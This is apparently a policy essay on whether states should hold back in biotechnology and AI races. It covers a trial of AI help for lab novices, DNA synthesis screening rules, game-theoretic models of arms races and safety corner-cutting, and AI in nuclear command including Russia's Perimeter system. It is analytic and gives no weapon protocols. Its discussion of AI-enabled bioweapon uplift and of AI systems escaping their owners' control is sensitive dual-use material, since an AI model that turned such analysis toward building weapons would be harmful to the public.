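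It is hard to tell whether biotechnology helps defenders or attackers more. A defender has to guess which agent will be used, and its vaccine must be safe for millions of people, while an attacker needs no regulator's approval. But the attacker must also produce the agent and release it effectively without harming its own side, and designing the agent well solves neither problem. Some defenses, such as protective masks, clean indoor air and spare hospital beds, work against many agents, and a state can provide them without handling pathogens.

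AI could make it easier or harder to detect outbreaks and to attribute them, or work out who caused them. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can recognize both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The same list includes a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US advisory body, that AI could help design biological agents that existing attribution methods would miss, though the commission also thinks AI can help investigators keep up.

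Attribution was difficult well before AI. Anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI eventually concluded that the attack came from the US Army's own biodefense institute and that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines there. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

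Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has made one institution, its new AI Biosecurity Lab, responsible for both speeding up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and keeping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an investigator in the trial described below, writing for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). Written tests do not show whether a chatbot can make an untrained person competent in a laboratory, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance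 in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters against dangerous biology requests switched off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no instruction in the methods. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

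The participants had five tasks, which together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks, as assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
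| All three, as forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The main result depends on only nine successful participants, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have outperformed the other. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, also notes that when only about 6 percent succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the outcome. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

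There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After the trial, the team pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a huge effect on novices, but only weak evidence about smaller effects.

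Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Confidence in AI fell among those who had access to it and rose among those who didn't. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

One explanation for the poor results is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through hands-on practice. If that is the obstacle, better chatbots might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that it was only part of the explanation. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the think tank RAND reviewed the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. In the original count, 56 people requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work.

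The notebooks show that many of the 56 people requested both the right materials and wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41 percent, compared with 21 percent of all 56. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

The 41 percent figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who picked the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Even with correct advice, a novice still has to carry out the experiment. But the reanalysis makes the original result much less reassuring, because developers can fix mistakes in advice.

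### Why developers can be more worried than the trial suggests

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but it did not think the model had reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI had begun treating a product as "High" risk in biology in July 2025 as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

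These judgments are compatible with the trial, mainly because they concern different people. A trained biologist can recognize a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason their novices gained so little while other studies found that AI sped up trained researchers' work. The models also differ. The newest in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks, almost a year before Mythos 5.

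The trial also measured an average, while a developer deciding on safeguards has to consider the worst plausible user. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The developers' evidence is also limited, because they are judging their own products and much of the testing takes place on paper.

For rivalry between states, AI's help for experts matters more than its help for novices, because a government with a weapons program would employ experts. States already have trained staff, money and time, and the trial provides almost no evidence about how much AI would add. Its results are mainly relevant to terrorists and lone attackers, who are also the people DNA screening is meant to stop.

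### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. To screen an order, the company checks it for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. As Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a company that finds one investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, wants the government to make screening compulsory. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that screens can lose business to one that doesn't.

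The United States adopted gene synthesis screening slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed how gene synthesis could be misused. Private developers wrote screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework.

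AI has made DNA screening harder. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 described computer tests in which AI-designed sequences exposed a gap in screening software. The software's developers released fixes before the study appeared. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from October 13, 2026, companies would have to judge sequences by what they do as well as by whether they resemble something on a list. The promised official guidance on how to do this had not appeared by early October.

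The White House issued a new policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
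- Suppliers must use screening systems verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will also test the systems by trying to defeat them.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its largest gap is that private laboratories and companies without federal funding can still buy from any supplier. NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also notes that a later administration could revise the policy and that NIST's duties depend on funding.

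Outside experts gave the new US rules on synthetic DNA qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he doubted that NIST would get the money in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and does little about the many machines already in laboratories. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

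A law could close the gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill by Senator Tom Cotton that would require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, and there is also a House bill. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. For the AI companies, screening is a second line of defense in case someone gets dangerous help from a model.

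Screening orders for synthetic DNA is unusual among biosecurity measures because a country gains from it even if its rivals do nothing. It does not deprive the army of any defensive tool, and it makes an attack by a small group harder. The cost falls on domestic companies, which might lose orders to foreign ones, but a country with a large market can shift part of that cost to foreign suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell to American customers, screening could spread to many countries without a treaty. Such a rule would not stop a government from making DNA in its own laboratories.

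### The case for competing with China

In the United States, the most prominent argument for moving faster came from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created. In its April 2025 report, the commission argued that China had treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for twenty years and was close to overtaking the United States. It warned that the United States might never catch up if China reached the decisive breakthroughs first. The commission recommended that the federal government spend at least $15 billion over five years and create a national office to coordinate policy. Its strategy was to speed up American innovation and slow China down.

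The commission was concerned about medicines, materials, food and fuel, soldiers' dependence on supply chains that run through China, and the military uses that a leader in biotechnology could develop. It did not propose biological weapons, and it also wanted safeguards. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports compulsory screening, notes that the report included gene synthesis screening. In September 2026 the commission announced two bills to protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data as critical infrastructure (Legal 500, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

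The worry about supply chains is better founded, because a country that cannot make its own medicines is vulnerable whatever its rival intends. The claim that a lead could become permanent is more speculative, because discoveries in biology often spread quickly through publications, patents and people who change jobs. Slowing China down also carries a risk that the commission tends to understate. If China sees the United States build up military biotechnology while trying to hold back China's own, it has more reason to suspect that American biodefense hides a weapons program, and the BWC provides no inspections to check.

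### Why states value biological weapons less than AI

A state can want to lead in biotechnology but have little use for biological weapons. An army can use AI every day to sort intelligence, plan supplies, defend networks and guide drones, whereas a biological weapon has only one use and is unreliable. Infected soldiers may keep fighting for days before they fall ill, and the effect depends on the weather and on how well the enemy protects itself. A contagious disease can also spread to the attacker's own troops and civilians, or to countries outside the war.

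The main attraction of biological weapons is deniability, because an outbreak may look natural. In 1763, British personnel at Fort Pitt tried to spread smallpox among Native Americans with items from a smallpox hospital. Letters from the time show their intent, but historians still cannot say whether the attempt caused the outbreaks that followed. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat, and investigators took years to trace the deaths to a release from a military plant.

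Deniability is useful for sabotage or assassination but much less so for deterrence, because a government cannot easily threaten an enemy with a weapon it denies having. If a rival has biological weapons, a state can respond without its own by protecting its people with vaccines and detectors and threatening to retaliate by other means. A substitute for AI is much harder to find, because a network under attack by fast software may need equally fast software to defend it.

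Not every government has accepted this reasoning. The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program in history after signing the ban. New tools could also change the calculation if they made the effects of a biological weapon more predictable for the state that used it.

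## When restraint by one side leaves it worse off

A state that gives up a weapon its rival keeps may lose a great deal or nothing. The result depends on both states' choices, so game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can help show which facts matter. The payoffs in the games below are illustrative rather than measured, and they stand for everything a government cares about, including safety, money and influence.

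### Two games that differ in one payoff

States A and B each decide whether to restrain themselves or arm, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A does better by arming in both cases, and so does B, so both arm and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, a rival will outpace a state that holds back. Trust would not help, because A would do better to arm even if it were certain that B would not.

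Now suppose a state that arms alone gets only 2. Its new weapon might, for instance, malfunction or frighten neutral countries into joining the other side.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A arms | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but may each run off after a rabbit. A now does best to hold back if B holds back, and to arm if B arms. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and arming is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so restraint is at least as good when p is one half or more. Inspections and reassurance can help here by raising p, though they would achieve nothing in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

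The required confidence also depends on how much A loses if it wrongly trusts B. If A got 0.5 instead of 0 for restraining alone, it would need to be only one-third confident. If the payoff were −7, perhaps because B could then conquer it, A would need to be about 89 percent confident. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that fear of this loss drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on its first suspicion.

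When American officials debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed that the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two groups could have reached these opposite conclusions even if they had agreed on how likely the Soviets were to build the bomb.

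Governments can also go wrong by leaving out one of the four outcomes. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build. Without that fourth outcome, arming looks like the best choice in the Stag Hunt too.

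### Catching a cheat in time

Rivals usually face each other for years, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A and B each hold back until they catch the other arming, and then arm for good. If B keeps the agreement, it gets 3 in every period. If B cheats, it gets 4 in each of the n periods before A finds out and 1 in each period after that.

B's choice depends on how much it values future payoffs, which economists express as a discount factor, d. If d is 0.9, a payoff in the next period counts for 90 percent of the same payoff now. A government that expects to lose power or be at war soon has a lower discount factor than one planning for decades. With this weighting, the average payoff from cheating over time is 4 × (1 − dⁿ) + 1 × dⁿ, which simplifies to 4 − 3dⁿ. B gains nothing by cheating as long as dⁿ is at least 1/3.

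| Discount factor | Longest delay in detection at which restraint still holds |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 periods |
| 0.9 | 10 periods |
| 0.8 | 4 periods |
| 0.5 | 1 period |

A patient rival is therefore fairly easy to restrain. With one-year periods and a discount factor of 0.9, B would have no reason to commit a violation even if A's spies took a decade to notice it.

All this depends on A's threat to resume arming, which would cut B's payoff from 3 to 1. The threat does not deter B if one successful breakout is decisive, because B would then get 4 in every later period, which is better than 3 however patient B is. Many cases will lie in between. If q is the chance that B's lead has already become permanent when A discovers it, the condition becomes that dⁿ × (1 − q) must be at least 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance of a permanent lead, the longest tolerable delay falls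 from ten periods to three. If q is above two thirds, the condition fails even if B is perfectly patient.

Monitoring a weapon that could be decisive therefore has to reveal a violation while A can still catch up. Jervis, drawing on Thomas Schelling, suggests that states can also limit the damage from a violation by breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before taking the next step, and it loses little if the other has not. States can scrap missiles in batches this way. It is less obvious how to divide restraint in AI into steps, although limiting one kind of system for a few months at a time would come close.

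Poor monitoring can keep a race going even when everyone would like to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that profit from advancing a technology but also raise the risk of a disaster that would hit them all. When that risk is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the companies cannot reliably tell who has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will quit.

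### Telling attack from defense

Weapons themselves affect the payoffs, and Jervis considers two of their properties especially important: the offense-defense balance, and whether outsiders can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense. The second property differs from what Vaynman and Volpe call distinguishability.

When defense has the advantage, one side can offset each dollar the other spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of its own. Each response is smaller than the build-up that provoked it, so the arms race slows. When attack has the advantage, each response is larger than the last, and whoever strikes first in a crisis gains. It is then too dangerous for either side to wait for clear evidence of what the other intends.

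If outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons without alarming its neighbors. An aggressor has to build recognizably different weapons, which warns the others. Jervis combines the two properties as follows.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defense look the same | Most dangerous. Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. | A security dilemma exists, but careful states can all be fairly safe. |
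| Attack and defense look different | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Others get warning of it. | Safest. Aggressors reveal themselves and usually fail. |

Jervis thinks defense had the advantage for most of history but was hard to distinguish from attack. Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous combination, largely because its leaders wrongly expected attackers to win quickly. They therefore armed fast, recruited allies in advance and rushed to mobilize. Then trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, Europe would have been in the safest position. After the war, Britain and France expected defense to dominate again, but they had misjudged tanks, and Germany defeated France in 1940. Governments could easily misjudge AI too.

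Nuclear weapons reverse some of these categories. Neither superpower could protect its cities, but each could secure a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Jervis treats this as equivalent to a defensive advantage because both sides can have it at once, it is relatively cheap, and it removes the reason to strike first. The threatening weapons are then those that would protect a country from retaliation, such as missile defenses or forces that hunt missile submarines.

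AI that finds software flaws belongs in the top row of the table because the search looks the same for attack and defense. Its column is uncertain, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's work suggests it may change as both sides search harder. As a rule of thumb, Jervis also says that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A secret stock of software flaws fits this description because it loses its value once the target learns of the flaws.

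Installed software patches, protective masks and clean indoor air cannot hurt anyone. They also reduce what a state loses if its rival cheats, so a state that invests in them can hold back with less confidence that its rival will too. But defenses can still help an aggressor. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover its troops. In 1936, Germany's foreign minister predicted that once Germany fortified its western border, the countries to its east would change their policies because they could no longer count on France to invade Germany.

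### Racing at the expense of safety

In the games above, an armed state harms only its rival. Advanced AI or an engineered pathogen might also escape its owner's control and harm everyone, so a state in a race has to decide how much speed to give up for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

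Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

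Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, where μ is the maximum capability. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, where e measures the enmity between teams. But cutting safety also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with a maximum capability of 1 choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such rivals, it is 80 percent.

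Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Applied to two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

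In this model, the race is safest when teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks, and the danger is that one of them wins. If every team's capability is known, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by its enmity toward the other teams, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster.

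In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model to states and allows for luck. It adds a parameter m for decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance determines who wins. Under its formula, a state ahead by 0.1 has a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99 percent chance when m is 50.

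More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, openness about capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less when decisiveness is low, while states that learn they are close cut corners drastically when it is high. Danger also grows if the eventual loser runs risky tests too, since each state then benefits less from its own caution.

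The history of the atomic bomb lends some support to the point about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish sooner. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, and there are other obvious explanations for growing secrecy during a world war.

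Neither model can be used to decide whether a government should enter a race, because both assume that everyone is already in it. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the option of staying out for later work. Both models also assume that safety only reduces performance, although it can improve performance by preventing a weapon from failing when it is needed. The models are most useful as a warning about the risks a state accepts when it decides to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that cares a lot about avoiding disaster will still lower its safety when it races against one that cares less.

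People may respond more to a rival's lead than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development that carried some risk to themselves. The maximum risk differed across three versions of the game, but unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition rather than with the level of risk or the participants' own attitudes to risk. Governments have advisers and more time to think, so the result may not apply to them, but it casts doubt on the idea that rivals will slow down once they understand the danger.

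Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do let states stop. They model two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant tasks. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning:

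- If it would be bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does.
- If it would be less bad, and especially if the two are nearly level, both race.
- In some cases between these, both prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will race. This is the Stag Hunt again.
- In others, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

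In the last case, restraint is asymmetric but not a mistake. The leader knows its rival will not pause, but pauses anyway because it expects racing to be worse. "We would fall behind" is therefore an incomplete argument against pausing when the technology could ruin both sides.

Suppose racing would turn certain defeat, worth 0, into certain victory, worth 1, but with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing is still the better choice unless the catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. Human extinction would easily be that bad, but a failed drone program would not. The 15 percent figure is the paper's estimate, based on surveys of experts, who disagree widely. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

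### Three conditions for falling behind

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, observe that Washington and Beijing both worry that restraint would give the other a strategic advantage. The longer argument against holding back alone comes down to three conditions, and the worry is justified only if all of them hold:

1. The capability that a state gives up would have given it an advantage, even after allowing for the capability's own dangers.
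2. The rival's advantage arrives before the state can answer it.
3. The rival would not have held back in return.

If three conditions are independent and each is 70 percent likely, the chance that all three hold is about one in three. A one-in-three chance of conquest would still be a good reason to arm, but evidence for one condition, such as a rival's large budget, is not enough to show that all three hold.

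### Fast adopters and unreliable systems

The case for adopting military technology quickly is strong. In 1940 German tanks broke through the Ardennes and France fell within weeks. AI might offer a similar advantage by helping an army find targets sooner, or a state find the flaws in its rival's networks first. Armies also learn by using a technology, so an army that waits for a perfect system may start years behind in experience as well as equipment.

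But France had tanks in 1940. Jervis quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that a properly concentrated French armored reserve could have cut off the German breakthrough and turned it into a disaster. France had not limited what it bought, but it fell behind in organization. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that broadly useful technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than its ability to invent them. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point applies this argument to AI. If armed forces absorb AI slowly, a state that delays one use of it may lose less than it fears.

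A fast adopter may also field a system that doesn't work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that military AI can fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions. This warning applies most to the army that deploys it first. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a state that arms alone gets 4 if its new system works and 0 if it fails. If the system works half the time, the payoff for arming alone averages 2, and with the other payoffs unchanged the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

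Hawks have two good replies. First, governments act on how reliable they expect a weapon to be, so an overconfident rival will still arm. Second, a rival's unreliable weapon can do terrible damage before it fails, so the restrained state may still get a payoff of 0 even if the rival gains little.

The first condition is therefore most plausible where errors do little harm and armies can correct them quickly. For example, a false alarm from scanning one's own networks wastes a few hours of an engineer's time. The condition is least plausible where a system would run only in rare emergencies and one error could be catastrophic, because nobody could gain the experience needed to make it reliable.

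### Time to answer

The case for the second condition is strongest if advanced AI brings a sudden breakthrough. The Modern War Institute essay describes one possibility, a superintelligence that could override cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command systems. It also points out that rivals might not see the breakthrough coming. An AI model leaves no airborne evidence like the radioactive particles that American and British aircraft collected in 1949, which revealed the first Soviet nuclear test. Even with that evidence, some senior officials refused to believe the test had happened.

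The same essay gives reasons to expect something slower. AI that helps find submarines or mobile missiles could also help hide them, for instance by controlling underwater drones that imitate a submarine. Leads may be short and hard to assess at the time. Kritski and Almeida add that AI is not a race with a finish line. If they are right, rivals are playing a repeated game in which a state that is behind this year can recover next year.

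Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, which suggests that a state could catch up quickly after falling behind. But the companies that made those models were trying as hard as they could, and a state that had closed its laboratories and lost its staff would take longer. Even a few months is enough time for a single devastating attack.

The form of restraint therefore matters. A state that keeps its researchers and computers, tests a system in the laboratory and declines only to deploy it has little catching up to do if its rival deploys one, while a state that also gives up the research has to start again. The first kind of restraint gives up less, but it also reassures the rival less, because the restrained state could deploy with just as little warning. A secure second-strike capability, strong network defenses or a credible threat to sabotage the rival's project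 would also give a restrained state more time to respond.

### What the rival would have done

The third condition is the hardest to test, because it concerns something that did not happen. In both games, each state's best response to an armed rival is to arm, so seeing B arm while A is also arming does not show what B would do if A stopped. People who argue that restraint is futile often point to a rival's arming anyway.

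Hawks can point to rivals with motives of their own, such as the Soviet Union with its biological weapons program. Skeptics can point to the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. It had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four when it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviets might have prevented the race by showing what they really had. But the United States kept building after learning the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so fear of a Soviet lead cannot explain the whole build-up.

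## What a state gives up by keeping AI out of nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). These promises would be reckless if restraint always put a state at a disadvantage, because no state can be sure that the others mean them. What a state gives up depends on how much it promises. It could promise only that no machine will order a launch, or it could promise to keep AI out of everything that leads up to the order.

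Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and direct nuclear forces. American doctrine divides this work into five functions, which Shanahan (2025) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI center.

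### What AI could do in each function

**Monitoring.** Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars track the missiles in flight. AI could combine their data faster than an officer can and help resolve conflicts between them. An error could lead a leader to believe that missiles are on their way when there are none, or hide a real attack until the first explosions. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, but AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans." China has been building early-warning satellites and radars, and Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping. Neither country has disclosed how much AI its warning systems use.

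Officers plan targets and routes long before a war. AI could find a cruise missile's best path around air defenses, for example. A mistake might send the missile into those defenses, but planners in peacetime have weeks to notice it. They would have much less time if they had to rewrite the plan during a war.

AI could help a leader decide whether to use nuclear weapons by summarizing intelligence, drafting options and forecasting how the enemy would respond to each. A wrong forecast could make a nuclear strike look safer, or waiting look more dangerous, than it is. National promises of human control cover this decision more clearly than any other part of nuclear command.

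Directing nuclear forces includes getting a leader's launch order to the crews. AI could route messages around damaged communications links, but a launch order is short, so AI would save little time. An error could cause a launch that nobody ordered or keep an order from arriving. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would have to steer itself across an ocean after launch.

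AI could help maintain nuclear forces by predicting which missile parts will soon fail, so that crews can replace them in time. Airlines and factories use similar software. If a prediction is wrong, crews replace a good part or miss a failing one, which ordinary inspections may still catch.

Outsiders know little about how far this has gone. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. A year later, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI tools to both their nuclear and conventional command systems. Plans may have changed, or the two writers may draw the boundary of nuclear command differently. The US Air Force alone owns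 more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other systems feed information into them.

### The argument from speed

A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take less than 15 minutes. Officers need part of that time to confirm the attack and send orders, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide. Most of the pressure to decide quickly comes from missiles in silos, because a rival knows where they are. To use them, a government may have to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land.

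In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that new weapons would shorten this time further. Hypersonic missiles can maneuver in flight, and stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect. Lowther and McGiffin feared that an attack with such weapons could leave the president unable to respond. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system to detect an attack, choose the response and direct the forces, following decisions made in advance.

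Russia already has a system built for a similar fear. The Soviet Union put Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, into service in 1985 because its leaders worried that an American strike could kill them before they gave an order. Former Soviet officers have described how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
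3. The system checked whether it could still reach the military high command.
4. If there were explosions and no contact, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

According to these accounts, Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia has not explained how it works today or whether it uses AI.

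A hawk can argue from this that restraint would put the United States at a disadvantage. If Russia can retaliate without its leaders and America cannot, Moscow might be tempted in a crisis to strike Washington first. American threats might also carry less weight, because a threat that nobody can call off is harder to dismiss as a bluff. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because they reduce human control.

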